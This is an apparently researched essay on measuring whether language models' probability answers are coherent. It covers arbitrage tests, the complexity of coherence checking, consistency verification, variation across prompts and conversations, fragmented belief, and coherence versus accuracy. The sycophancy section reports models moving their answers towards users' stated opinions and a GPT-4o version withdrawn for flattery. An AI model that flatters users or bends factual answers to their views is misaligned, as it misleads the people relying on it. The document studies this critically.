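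In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in complete sets of comparisons among 20 items. On a set from ancient history, they estimated that 9.5% of DeepSeek-R1's comparisons and 14.7% of OpenAI's o4-mini's would have to be reversed to produce a timeline. Checking for a contradiction is easy, but finding the smallest number of reversals is too hard to do exactly on large sets, so these figures are upper bounds.

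For probabilities, the corresponding condition is roughly that the groups of questions do not form a loop. Suppose a model gives a full set of probabilities for A and B together, and another for B and C together. If both sets imply the same probability for B, a single distribution over A, B and C always fits both. We can construct one by treating A and C as independent once B is known. Adding a third set of probabilities, for A and C, closes the loop and removes the guarantee. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) gives a new proof of Vorob'ev's 1962 theorem, which states exactly which arrangements of groups have this guarantee. A tester who used only those arrangements would never ask about all three pairs in the example.

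### What a complete check costs

For a fixed rung, the number of groups grows as a fixed power of the number of claims, and each group takes a limited amount of work. The total work is therefore polynomial in the number of claims, but it can still be large. 100 claims form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five.

As mentioned earlier, checking whether a whole set of credences is coherent is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a correct "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The problem is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every other problem in NP. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) includes a short proof that coherence checking meets both conditions:

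1. If n credences are coherent, some distribution that gives positive probability to only a small number of states, at most n + 1, produces them. Anyone who has this distribution can verify it by adding up the probabilities.
2. If every credence is 1, the question becomes whether all the claims can be true together. This is propositional satisfiability, or SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A fast method for credences would therefore also solve SAT.

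*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) notes that checking coherence can be NP-complete for credences even where it is easy for full beliefs. One example is checking claims that pairs of statements match or differ in truth value. For full beliefs, a tester can suppose that A is true, follow the claims from one statement to the next, and look for a clash. But *From Bell Inequalities to Tsirelson's Theorem* (2008) explains that the task is NP-complete when the input is the probability that each statement is true and the probability that each pair matches. Replacing full beliefs with credences removes the preface paradox but can make a complete test harder.

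These results concern the worst case, which a tester can often avoid by choosing questions with few possible outcomes. NP-completeness also doesn't show that a problem takes exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that a form of SAT takes exponential time. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Whether any NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time is still an open question, known as P versus NP.

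### Whether an unreachable norm is fair

Probabilism also requires credence 1 in every logical truth, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. If no real thinker can meet it, calling a model irrational for falling short may seem unfair.

Dragonevskiy is wrong to infer from NP-completeness that any bounded thinker, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some rung. The hard problem is checking credences that come from elsewhere, and a thinker can avoid it by generating its own credences in a way that guarantees coherence. Suppose a program keeps a list of 1,000 imagined states of affairs and gives each statement a credence equal to the share of those states in which it is true. These credences are quick to compute and coherent for every combination of "and", "or" and "not". The program could never give 0.9 to each of the three claims, because at most two of them are true in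 any state on its list.

The problem becomes hard again when the list has to fit the evidence. A program that has learned thousands of facts from different sources needs states in which all of them hold, and finding even one is an instance of SAT. The list also doesn't help with mathematics, since the program may be unable to tell whether a state in which some unproved conjecture is true is possible. So a program can easily be coherent, but not while taking account of everything it has learned. The complaint about fairness is strongest against this harder demand, which is also the one users care about.

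The usual reply, that an ideal can be worth approaching, needs some reason to think that getting closer to it is an improvement. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, summarises the reason that Julia Staffel gives in the book *Unsettled Thoughts*. From any incoherent credences, there is some way of moving towards coherence that is sure to make them more accurate and also to reduce the loss that a bettor can guarantee. Konek thinks that the argument needs only a small amendment. The three claims illustrate it:

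| Credence in each claim | Guaranteed profit per unit | Brier score if two claims are true | Brier score if none is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.233 | 0.83 | 2.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.133 | 0.72 | 1.92 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Credences of 0.8 are still incoherent, but they are better than 0.9 on both counts whichever claims are true. The direction of the change matters, though. Leaving the first two credences at 0.9 and cutting the third to 0.2 would make them coherent, but if claims 1 and 3 turned out to be true, it would also make them less accurate, raising the Brier score from 0.83 to 1.46.

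The philosopher Babic objects that if approximate coherence is the standard, judgements about which of two incoherent thinkers is more rational depend too much on luck. This is a problem for anyone ranking models by rationality, but less of one for a tester who reports the arbitrage profit as a measure of how badly the answers fit together.

Settling for approximate coherence does not avoid the computational difficulty either, because measuring the distance to the nearest coherent credences is at least as hard as finding out whether that distance is zero. But thinkers can benefit from satisfying the constraints of a lower rung without knowing how far they are from full coherence. Dragonevskiy proves that moving to the credences nearest in squared distance that satisfy the constraints of any one rung improves the Brier score in every possible state. Suppose that the model with credence 0.9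 in each of the three claims also has credence 0.3 in the negation of claim 1. Changing its credences in claim 1 and its negation to 0.8 and 0.2 is sure to improve its accuracy, although its credences in the three claims still conflict.

Logical induction, a theory that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, weakens the norm instead. De Finetti's bettor has unlimited time to look for a Dutch book, but in logical induction, as Dragonevskiy describes it, credences are rational if no trader limited to polynomial time can exploit them. A thinker is then not at fault for a conflict that would take impossibly long to find, but is still at fault for the conflict among the three claims, which is quick to find.

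A limit on time is fairer than a limit on the number of claims. An inconsistent ring of 1,000 full beliefs passes every rung up to 999, so a tester who excused every conflict above rung 3 would excuse it. Yet a simple program can detect the inconsistency by counting the "different" claims. This kind of counting may still be hard for language models. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues found that transformers, the type of network behind most current models, have trouble learning such patterns robustly.

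### Finding the conflict in a set of claims

Programs that write reports or answer questions from many documents need to check whether the claims they collect are consistent, and they often use a language model to do this. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives an example of three claims about a train: it arrives at 8 or at 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot.

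Song and colleagues had GPT-4o judge sets of statements both by comparing every pair and by reading the whole set. They scored it with macro-F1, which averages its performance on consistent and inconsistent sets. A model that called every set inconsistent would score 0.42. On sets like the one about the train, GPT-4o scored 0.49 when comparing pairs and 0.71 when reading the whole set. On a second collection, where every inconsistent set did contain a contradictory pair, it scored 0.57 with pairs and 0.93 with the whole set.

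In the second result, the pairwise method raised too many false alarms, so conflicts that don't show up in any pair can't explain it. Wrongly flagging a single pair is enough to reject the whole set, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of claims. With 30 claims there are 435 pairs, so a judge with an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each pair would reject a consistent set almost 99% of the time.

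He and colleagues' method, QXR, searches for minimal conflicting sets, which are inconsistent sets that become consistent if any one claim is removed. Suppose that the three claims from the example are hidden among 32, with claims 1 and 2 in the first half and claim 3 in the second:

1. The judge finds the whole set inconsistent but each half consistent, so the conflict must cross the halves.
2. The program keeps the second half fixed and shrinks the first, asking the judge at each step whether the conflict remains, until only claims 1 and 2 are left.
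3. It then keeps those two fixed and shrinks the second half until only claim 3 is left.
4. It deletes a claim from the conflict and starts again if the judge still finds the set inconsistent. When several conflicts overlap, it looks for a small number of deletions that breaks all of them.

The number of judgements needed to find one conflict grows in proportion to k log N, where k is the number of claims in the conflict and N is the total number of claims. He and colleagues also prove that finding three conflicting claims among 32 takes at least 13 judgements in the worst case. Checking every group of three would take 4,960.

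The researchers compared QXR with asking the same model once for the largest consistent subset. One test used claims based on small factual edits to Wikipedia (VitaminC), another claims with evidence for and against them (FEVER), and a third passages retrieved for a question (RAMDocs). The table includes the two cases where the single request did better overall.

| Judge and data | Valid claims kept, single request | Valid claims kept, QXR | Kept claims that were valid, single request | Kept claims that were valid, QXR |
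|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, VitaminC | 57.4% | 96.8% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, VitaminC | 61.7% | 95.7% | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, FEVER | 98.4% | 95.8% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, RAMDocs | 81.4% | 85.4% | 96.2% | 88.7% |

QXR scored higher than the single request on F1, which combines the two measures, with all seven judges on VitaminC, six of seven on FEVER and four of five on RAMDocs. The single request usually failed by deleting far too many claims. However, every conflict planted in the VitaminC sets was a contradictory pair. The largest gains therefore show that a step-by-step search deletes fewer valid claims, but they provide little evidence about how it handles conflicts that appear only among three or more claims.

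QXR also leaves the judge the hard task of deciding whether large sets are consistent. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) hid contradictions in long lists of premises, and none of the open reasoning models it tested reached the study's 95% threshold for detecting them. In QXR, any conflict the judge misses stays in the final set. Judges also report conflicts that don't exist. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) gave four models sets of statements that refer to each other's truth in a circle but have exactly one consistent solution. The models called these sets inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than comparable sets without circular references. In QXR, this mistake removes a valid claim.

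### Sound steps and wrong answers

A model's written reasoning can also be sound at every step but inadequate as a whole. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had people examine 2,598 responses from three open models to questions that require combining several facts. A response counted as locally sound if the evidence and earlier steps supported every step, and as globally sufficient if the reasoning addressed the question and established the submitted answer. Of the 313 responses that were not globally sufficient, 145 were locally sound.

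In one of these cases, the question was which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give*, Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck*, and Jewison was born first, but it then answered *Please Give*. These four claims cannot all be true, but any three of them can be true together, so the conflict first appears on rung 4.

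In 69 of the 145 cases, the reasoning established the right answer but the model submitted another, as it did with the films. In 51, the reasoning addressed a different question from the one asked, and in 25 it stopped short of establishing the right answer. Reasoning about the wrong question can be consistent, so the study's 46% figure is not a rate of hidden inconsistency.

Programs that compare a response with the evidence missed most of these failures. Chu and colleagues set three such programs to flag no more than 5% of reliable responses. The best caught 11% of the 145 failures, compared with 41% of the responses that contained an unsupported step. A judge that saw only the reasoning and the answer, and checked whether the reasoning established the answer, caught 57% of the cases in which the model submitted an answer other than the one it had established.

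## Answers that agree within one conversation but not across conversations

Qwen3-8B made its conflicting claims about the two films in one response, where a reader could compare them. When conflicting answers come from separate conversations, neither the model nor any one user may ever have access to all of them.

A model can give one coherent set of answers after one opening and a different coherent set after another, because two conversations share only the model's weights. Suppose a model gives p a probability of 0.7 and not-p a probability of 0.3 in one conversation, then reverses them in another. Each conversation passes the negation test because its two probabilities sum to 1, but no single probability distribution fits all four answers.

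### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy proves that even a model that has learned its training text perfectly can give answers that agree within one conversation but not across conversations. Suppose half of the text comes from an author who asserts p and half from an author who asserts not-p. Each author is consistent, but the first writes formally 70% of the time and the second only 30% of the time. If each has written 1,000 texts, then 1,000 of the 2,000 texts are formal, and 700 of those assert p. The model therefore gives p a probability of 0.7 after a formal opening and 0.3 after an informal one.

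The model is coherent within either style, because a weighted average of coherent credences is coherent, but it is incoherent across styles. A bettor can buy a one-unit bet on p for 0.3 in an informal conversation and sell one for 0.7 in a formal one. If p is true, the two payouts cancel, and if p is false, neither bet pays, so the bettor keeps 0.4 either way. Dragonevskiy gives the profit as 0.4, but the bettor has staked one unit on each bet. Under the cap on total stakes that the paper uses elsewhere, the profit is 0.2 per unit staked.

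More text or a larger model would not remove the conflict, because this model already predicts as well as possible. Pre-training scores each prediction in its own context and never compares the probabilities the model gives p in different contexts, so Dragonevskiy later adds this comparison to the training.

An obvious objection is that style is evidence about the author, so a reader who knew the two authors would also expect a formal text to assert p. Strictly, a credence of 0.7 in p given a formal text supports only a bet that is called off if the text is informal. No set of such bets guarantees a profit, because the model's probabilities for p and for the style of the text all fit one distribution.

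Dragonevskiy accepts this as a defence of the model's predictions but not of its answers to users. Someone who wants to know whether p is true can word the question formally or informally, and the choice of wording is not evidence about p. The bettor can ask the question both ways, and neither bet is called off.

The reply is convincing when the choice of wording is arbitrary, but sometimes the wording is evidence about who is asking. For example, a question full of medical terms may come from a doctor who has already ruled out the common causes of a symptom. Dragonevskiy therefore applies the requirement only to wordings that the model's deployer has declared equivalent.

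It is also doubtful whether the result is about belief. The 0.7 is the probability that a formal text will assert p, and by Hofweber and colleagues' argument, a model with only this training has no beliefs. Dragonevskiy similarly describes the defect as a mismatch between simulating writers, which the training rewards, and assisting users, which requires giving the same answer whatever style they write in.

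### Changing the format of a question

To see whether real models behave like this, Dragonevskiy tested four small ones on 600 groups of related claims, some about fictional objects and others about real capitals, mountains, rivers and people's ages. The two formats that gave usable readouts were yes or no in Russian and true or false in English. Before the experiment, Dragonevskiy had decided to abandon the project if every model's median arbitrage profit was below 0.05, and all four were below it.

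The table gives Dragonevskiy's more detailed results. The negation columns give the median profit from betting on a claim and its negation in the same format. The last column gives the mean profit from betting on one claim across the two formats.

| Model | Median, main tests pooled | Negation, Russian | Negation, English | Across formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.472 | 0.165 | 0.151 |
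| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.177 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.038 | 0.105 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.052 | 0.117 | 0.070 |

A profit of 0.151 across formats means that the smallest model's two probabilities for the same claim differed by 0.30 on average. For a quarter of the claims, they differed by more than 0.5.

Dragonevskiy concludes that the models are close to coherent within a format and that most of their incoherence lies between formats. The pooled medians support this, but the negation columns don't. In Russian, the smallest model's median for negation is 0.472, near the maximum of 0.5, which a model reaches by giving a claim and its negation both a probability of 1 or both 0. These failures are hard to see in the pooled figure because it also covers paraphrases, conjunctions and chains of comparisons, and a model can pass many of those tests just by being extremely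 confident. Dragonevskiy later found that nearly all the probabilities from the 3B and 7B Qwen models were close to 0 or 1.

The comparison across formats also changes the language, which makes it hard to identify the cause of a difference in answers. The answers may differ because different people write in Russian and in English, as in the two-author example, or because a small model understands one language less well. Dragonevskiy notes that finding a pattern that fits the theorem after the fact does not test the theorem.

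Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. When Dragonevskiy paired claims with their negations or paraphrases, the 7B model's median profit was zero for capitals and ages, but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. When a model has no firm answer to recall, its answer depends more on how the question is asked.

### Changing what surrounds the question

A cleaner comparison keeps the language and the questions fixed and changes only the rest of the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar did this with GPT-OSS-120B, using their 14 questions about a stock's next-day return. The mean profit was about 0.002 when they asked each question in its own session. It fell almost to zero when they put all 14 in one prompt, and rounding could account for most of what remained.

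Putting more questions in one prompt did not always produce this improvement. Prompts that paired an event with its complement, such as "below −1" and "not below −1", lowered the profit, but prompts that paired events with a looser logical relation raised it. The model apparently made its numbers consistent when the relation between them was obvious. This is useful to someone who needs coherent forecasts and knows all the questions in advance. But two users who each asked all 14 questions could still receive coherent sets of forecasts that disagreed with each other.

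Adding information to the prompt sometimes made the answers less coherent. Naming the company raised the profit a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. Including a count of how many past returns lay in each range lowered the profit, but telling the model to count them itself and use the proportions as a starting point raised it sharply.

Andrews and Sarkar also added one of seven personal remarks to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the remarks raised the profit by up to a factor of ten. The largest increases came from a remark that the user felt "really optimistic" and one that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had a significant effect.

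In each of these tests, all 14 sessions contained the same remark, so the profits don't come from comparing answers given with a remark to answers given without it. The remark made the 14 answers less coherent with one another, though it could have changed the model's view of the stock without doing so.

A slight pull towards the number in the remark would be enough to cause this. Suppose the model's probabilities for the four ranges of returns start out coherent, and the remark moves each one 5% of the way towards 0.7. Their sum rises from 1 to 0.95 + 0.05 × 2.8 = 1.09. A bettor who stakes a quarter of a unit against each range then makes 0.0225, about eleven times the original profit. This is only one possible mechanism, and it would not explain the effect of the coffee.

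### Stability across contexts as a sign of accuracy

Answers that change less when irrelevant text is added may be more trustworthy. *Is This Your Final Answer?* tests this idea by prefacing each question with a sentence that is on the same topic but has no bearing on the answer. For example, "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" comes before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The researchers collected 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with such sentences added, then scored how similar the two sets were, with 1 meaning that the added text made no difference.

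The table compares this score with a common alternative, which is to repeat one prompt many times and measure how often the answers agree. The values show how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 16 models. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Questions | Adding neutral sentences | Repeating one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.917 | 0.861 |
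| Facts in long answers | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Writing code | 0.847 | 0.812 |
| Hard factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| Common sense | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 |

Adding sentences worked better than repeating the prompt on all six sets of questions, though sometimes only slightly. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently a model answers in one context, but a model can consistently give a wrong answer there that it would not give in another. On the hard factual questions, agreement between repeated answers overstated the models' accuracy much more than stability across contexts did.

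Neither method helped much with statistics questions. The models gave the same wrong answer to many of these questions regardless of what text came first, probably because the models share some misconceptions.

### When the user's opinion moves the answer

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, classify it as a failure of consistency across conversations. Each reply may look coherent by itself, and the problem becomes visible only when someone compares replies to users with different opinions. Pres and colleagues write the requirement as

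f(g(x)) = f(x)

where f(x) is the model's answer to a prompt x, and g changes only the opinion that the user expresses. To test it, researchers keep the question fixed, vary the stated opinion and measure how far the answer moves towards it. The problem also occurs in widely used products. OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after its flattery frustrated users.

A user's opinion, unlike an irrelevant remark, can be evidence, so a model is not always wrong to change its answer in response. Suppose a model gives p a probability of 0.5 when the user expresses no opinion, 0.8 when the user believes p, and 0.2 when the user believes not-p. When the user believes p, the model's odds on p rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which is the right update if such a user is four times as likely to believe p when it is true as when it is false.

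A tester can separately ask the model how often users of this kind are right. If it answers that they are right no more often than chance, their opinions should leave the probability at 0.5, so a model that moved away from 0.5 has given conflicting answers. If it answers that they are right 80% of the time, its answers are coherent, although it may be far too trusting. The user with the gut feeling in Andrews and Sarkar's study had disclaimed any expertise, so that remark gave the model very little reason to change its probability.

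Some answers should differ between users. Pres and colleagues discuss models that adapt to the values of different groups and so should reply differently to a question on which those values conflict. They would still require a model to treat members of the same group alike and not to impose one group's values on another. A tester has to separate the factual part of an answer from the part that depends on values, because two people with different values who ask whether a bridge is safe should get the same probability of collapse.

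### Which unit should be coherent

Any two people who disagree can be exploited in the same way as the model in the two-author example. If one has credence 0.7 in p and the other has 0.3, a bettor who deals with both can make a sure profit, even if both people are rational. A conflict between conversations therefore shows that a model is incoherent only if the conversations belong to one thinker.

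The simplest candidate for what holds the beliefs is the network, the weights shared by every conversation. Chalmers rejects this in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that users talk to "virtual entities" tied to the memory of a particular conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that one of his reasons is that a model behaves too differently across contexts for any coherent description to fit. They also favour the conversation over the network, but if a service switches to a different model partway through, they count a new mind, while Chalmers counts the same one. Their reason is that the new model rereads the transcript and builds its own internal states from it.

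If a thinker is defined as whatever turns out to be coherent, then a contradiction between two conversations is a reason to count two thinkers, and no coherence test could find one thinker that is incoherent across conversations. The tester therefore needs to decide what counts as one thinker before seeing the answers.

Smolin and Wilder provide some independent evidence about how much conversations share. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason several times about the same case without committing to a number, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A model's answers after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict its answers after another, but usually less well than answers that followed the same reasoning.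 Degrees of belief, in Smolin and Wilder's sense, therefore seem to belong partly to the network and partly to the conversation.

Andrews recommends an intermediate choice, the assigned role. Beckmann and Butlin describe some evidence that roles affect more than the wording of answers. In one study, the internal direction that marks claims as true or false depended on which character the model was playing. If this is generally true, then when a model gives one answer as a doctor and a contradictory answer as a conspiracy theorist, there may be no single believer who holds both beliefs.

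Assigning a role does not guarantee coherence, however. Andrews cites a study in which roles such as "economist" made models' choices among goods less consistent. A test can also keep the role fixed across separate conversations. Andrews and Sarkar told the model in every session that it was a probabilistic forecaster but asked each question in a new session, so their test requires a forecaster to be coherent across users.

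For most practical purposes, the best unit to test seems to be the assistant character across conversations. Testing the whole network as one unit would count a villain's lies in a story as contradictions of the model's factual answers, and testing each conversation separately would miss sycophancy. People who consult a model as a forecaster or medical adviser expect it to give the next person the same probability for the same event, whichever view of its identity is correct.

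Even if each conversation has its own mind, one can still ask why those minds disagree, since two fresh sessions have the same evidence. If that evidence permits only one credence, at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. If it permits several, both answers may be reasonable, but a difference that comes only from wording or chance gives users no reason to prefer either.

### Fragmented belief

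Philosophers have long discussed people whose beliefs are inconsistent. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

Lewis thought his beliefs were divided into internally consistent fragments that guided him on different occasions, so the three beliefs never operated at the same time. This also explains why the contradiction did little harm. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, but someone who reasons within one consistent fragment at a time never reasons from a contradiction.

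Robert Stalnaker developed a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984). He treats a state of belief as the set of possibilities that a person has not ruled out. In such a state, the person believes whatever is true in all of those possibilities, and so believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Real people don't believe all the consequences of their beliefs, which Stalnaker explains partly by saying that a person can be in several belief states at once. Someone may believe p in one state and q in another without believing "p and q" in either. Part of reasoning is bringing these states together.

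Andy Egan argues in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that fragmentation can even be an advantage for thinkers with unreliable sources of belief. If perception sometimes produces false beliefs automatically, a thinker with a single system of beliefs would have to adjust its other beliefs to fit each mistake. In a fragmented thinker, the mistake stays in one fragment, and others keep the information needed to correct it.

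In *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo point out that many English speakers cannot think of a word that ends in "mt", but will agree at once that "dreamt" is one. It is misleading to say simply that these speakers know, or don't know, that "dreamt" ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo instead describe such a person with a table that lists the information available to them for each purpose, such as answering a particular question. This suits language models, because a coherence tester already has a table of prompts and the answers each one produced.

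On this approach, coherence within a fragment is the norm that a limited thinker can hope to meet, and coherence across all fragments is at most an ideal. The approach is attractive because a large set of beliefs is hard to check all at once. The model in the two-author example would also meet this norm, since it has one coherent fragment for formal questions and another for informal ones.

Treating every conversation as a separate fragment excuses too much incoherence. Each fragment in Andrews and Sarkar's main test would contain only one answer, and any probability from 0 to 1 for a single uncertain event is coherent by itself. Even the least coherent of their 15 models would therefore pass.

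The norm constrains a model's answers only if there are fewer fragments than conversations and the tester can say which prompts lead to which fragment. For example, a model might have one fragment for questions in Russian and another for questions in English. That hypothesis is testable because it predicts that the answers within each language will be coherent with each other. The negation results in Dragonevskiy's experiment count against it for at least the smallest model, which was far from coherent in either language.

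### What coherence within fragments leaves out

The accuracy argument also counts against a fragmented model when applied to the model as a whole. If we treat the credences of 0.7 and 0.3 from the two-author example as two answers to one question, their combined Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 whether p is true or false. Answering 0.5 both times would score 0.50 in either case. Coherence within each style does not prevent this sure loss of accuracy, because the improvement requires comparing the two styles.

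Coherence within each fragment also does not prevent sure losses of money across fragments. Suppose one department of a company asks a model formally whether a supplier will go bankrupt, is told the probability is 0.7, and pays 0.7 for a contract that pays 1 if it does. Another department asks informally, is told 0.3, and sells the same contract for 0.3. The company loses 0.4 whether or not the supplier goes bankrupt, even though the advice each department followed was coherent.

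A fragmented thinker can also miss conclusions that its information supports. If a model treats p as true in one kind of conversation and "if p then q" as true in another, it may never conclude q in either. Mistakes can survive in the same way, as when Lewis could not discover that one of his three beliefs about Princeton was false until he considered them together. A program that collects a model's answers from many conversations has to look for these missed conclusions and conflicts itself.

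Answers in one fragment are a poor guide to answers in another. If a model were coherent across conversations and gave p a probability of 0.7 in one, we could expect it to give not-p a probability of 0.3 in any other with the same evidence. Capable models retain some of this predictability, since Smolin and Wilder could predict their answers to 16 different prompts from one inferred degree of belief per case. But they measured this for particular models and subjects, and coherence within each conversation does not guarantee it. A hospital that tests a model with carefully worded questions needs separate evidence that the answers will be the same when a worried patient asks.

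## What a coherent set of answers does not show

Coherence tests need no answer key, so they don't compare a model's answers with the facts. A hospital might find that a model gives the same coherent answers however a patient words a question, and still not know whether those answers are right. Coherence may still be a useful guide to accuracy, since there is some evidence that coherent answers are usually accurate.

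### How closely coherence tracks accuracy

Andrews and Sarkar compared their 15 models' forecasts with what the stocks later did. Ranking the models by arbitrage profit, which is calculated without using outcomes, gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The models differed little in accuracy, though, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in arbitrage profit but only 32 in accuracy. Skill can improve forecasts of next-day returns only slightly. If the returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only its shape would expect a score of about 0.205. Some of the models may also have seen the returns in training, and a model that had memorised them would be accurate and coherent without being good at forecasting.

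Part of the correlation is unavoidable because incoherence itself reduces accuracy. For the least coherent model, whose mean profit was 0.199, moving to the nearest coherent probabilities is sure to improve the Brier score by an average of at least 0.199²/14, or about 0.003. That is roughly a seventh of the gap between the best and worst scores.

Potash looked at the same relationship within each model by comparing its direct answers with the totals implied by its other answers. In all seven models, larger gaps between the two went with larger errors in the direct answers, with rank correlations from 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A user could therefore treat a large gap as a warning, even without knowing the right answer.

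As Potash points out, some of this is arithmetic. Two answers that disagree cannot both be right, so

gap ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the implied total

If two estimates of the same probability differ by 0.5 in log-odds, at least one must be off by 0.25 or more. But a gap of zero does not show that either is accurate, because both could be wrong by the same amount in the same direction. When the gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 0.1 or less, its direct answers were still off by 0.41 on average, or about 10 percentage points near 50%.

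If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the arithmetic alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37 between the gap and the direct answer's error. Haiku's 0.40 is barely higher. Real errors may not be independent, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that correlations of this size are weak evidence of a deeper connection between coherence and accuracy.

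A gap between the direct answer and the implied total also doesn't show which is more accurate. When Gemini's gap exceeded 0.5, the implied total was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku, however, the direct answers had a smaller average error (0.89) than the implied totals (1.41).

### Better models do better on both

How closely consistency tracks accuracy also depends on which rule is checked. Paleka and colleagues measured how strongly violations of each of their ten rules correlated with Brier scores across a range of forecasters. A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

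| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 correlation is the highest of 20 from a small group of forecasters, so it probably overstates how well the conditional check would do on new forecasters. Still, both conditional checks did well on both sets of questions, perhaps partly because a forecaster who says 50% to everything fails them but passes the negation check.

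These correlations could also arise because more capable models are both more coherent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The correlations were 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news articles, not far below those for the ten checks combined. An ordinary exam might therefore have provided much of the same information about forecasting accuracy as the coherence tests.

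If general ability explains the correlation, making a model more coherent won't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to fit its answers to related questions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

Two models can also score the same on coherence but differ greatly in accuracy. In Potash's test, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same mean gap, 0.26, but GLM's average error was 0.41 and Gemini's was 0.73.

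### Coherent but false

Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster gives probability 1 to every claim that would be true if this happened and 0 to every other claim. These probabilities would all be correct if every stock did rise by 150%, which is possible, so no bettor can guarantee a profit against the forecaster.

On the 14 stock-return events, the dogmatist's Brier score is 8/14, or 0.57, unless the return lands in the highest range. The incoherent forecaster who assigns 50% to every event is far more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.25.

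Philosophers have long discussed a more general version of this problem. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together, not by resting on a foundation of beliefs that need no support. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two standard objections. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it gives no reason to think that the beliefs match anything outside them. The alternative systems objection is that any coherent system is contradicted by other systems that are equally coherent, and two systems that contradict each other cannot both be wholly true.

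Most coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. On this view, coherence can strengthen beliefs only if they already have some justification. The usual comparison is with witnesses in court. Suppose that one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime, and that each witness names the culprit half the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names John, the probability that he is guilty is 0.5. If a second, independent witness also names him, it rises to 0.9.

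The rise depends on the witnesses being more reliable than chance and independent of each other. If both picked names at random, their agreement would leave the probability at 0.1. If the second witness repeated the first, it would stay at 0.5. Repeated answers from one model are hard to treat as corroboration because they may not be independent. Separate sessions share the same weights, so a mistake learned in training can appear in all of them. Their agreement is much more like one witness repeating a statement than several witnesses giving their own.

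### Why more coherence need not mean more truth

Coherentists usually want beliefs to support each other, not just to be consistent or obey the laws of probability. For example, "John was at the scene of the robbery", "John owns the type of gun the robber used" and "John deposited a large sum the next day" support each other. A tester might hope that a score for mutual support would be a better sign of truth than a score for consistency or obeying the laws of probability.

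Adding to a story often makes it more coherent. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly, but adding "Tweety is a penguin" explains how both can be true. Yet the three claims are less likely to all be true than the first two alone, because they say more. This comparison can change if each claim comes from a separate source, because the third source's report is also evidence. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson gave an example in which the larger, more coherent set is also more probable once all the reports are taken into account.

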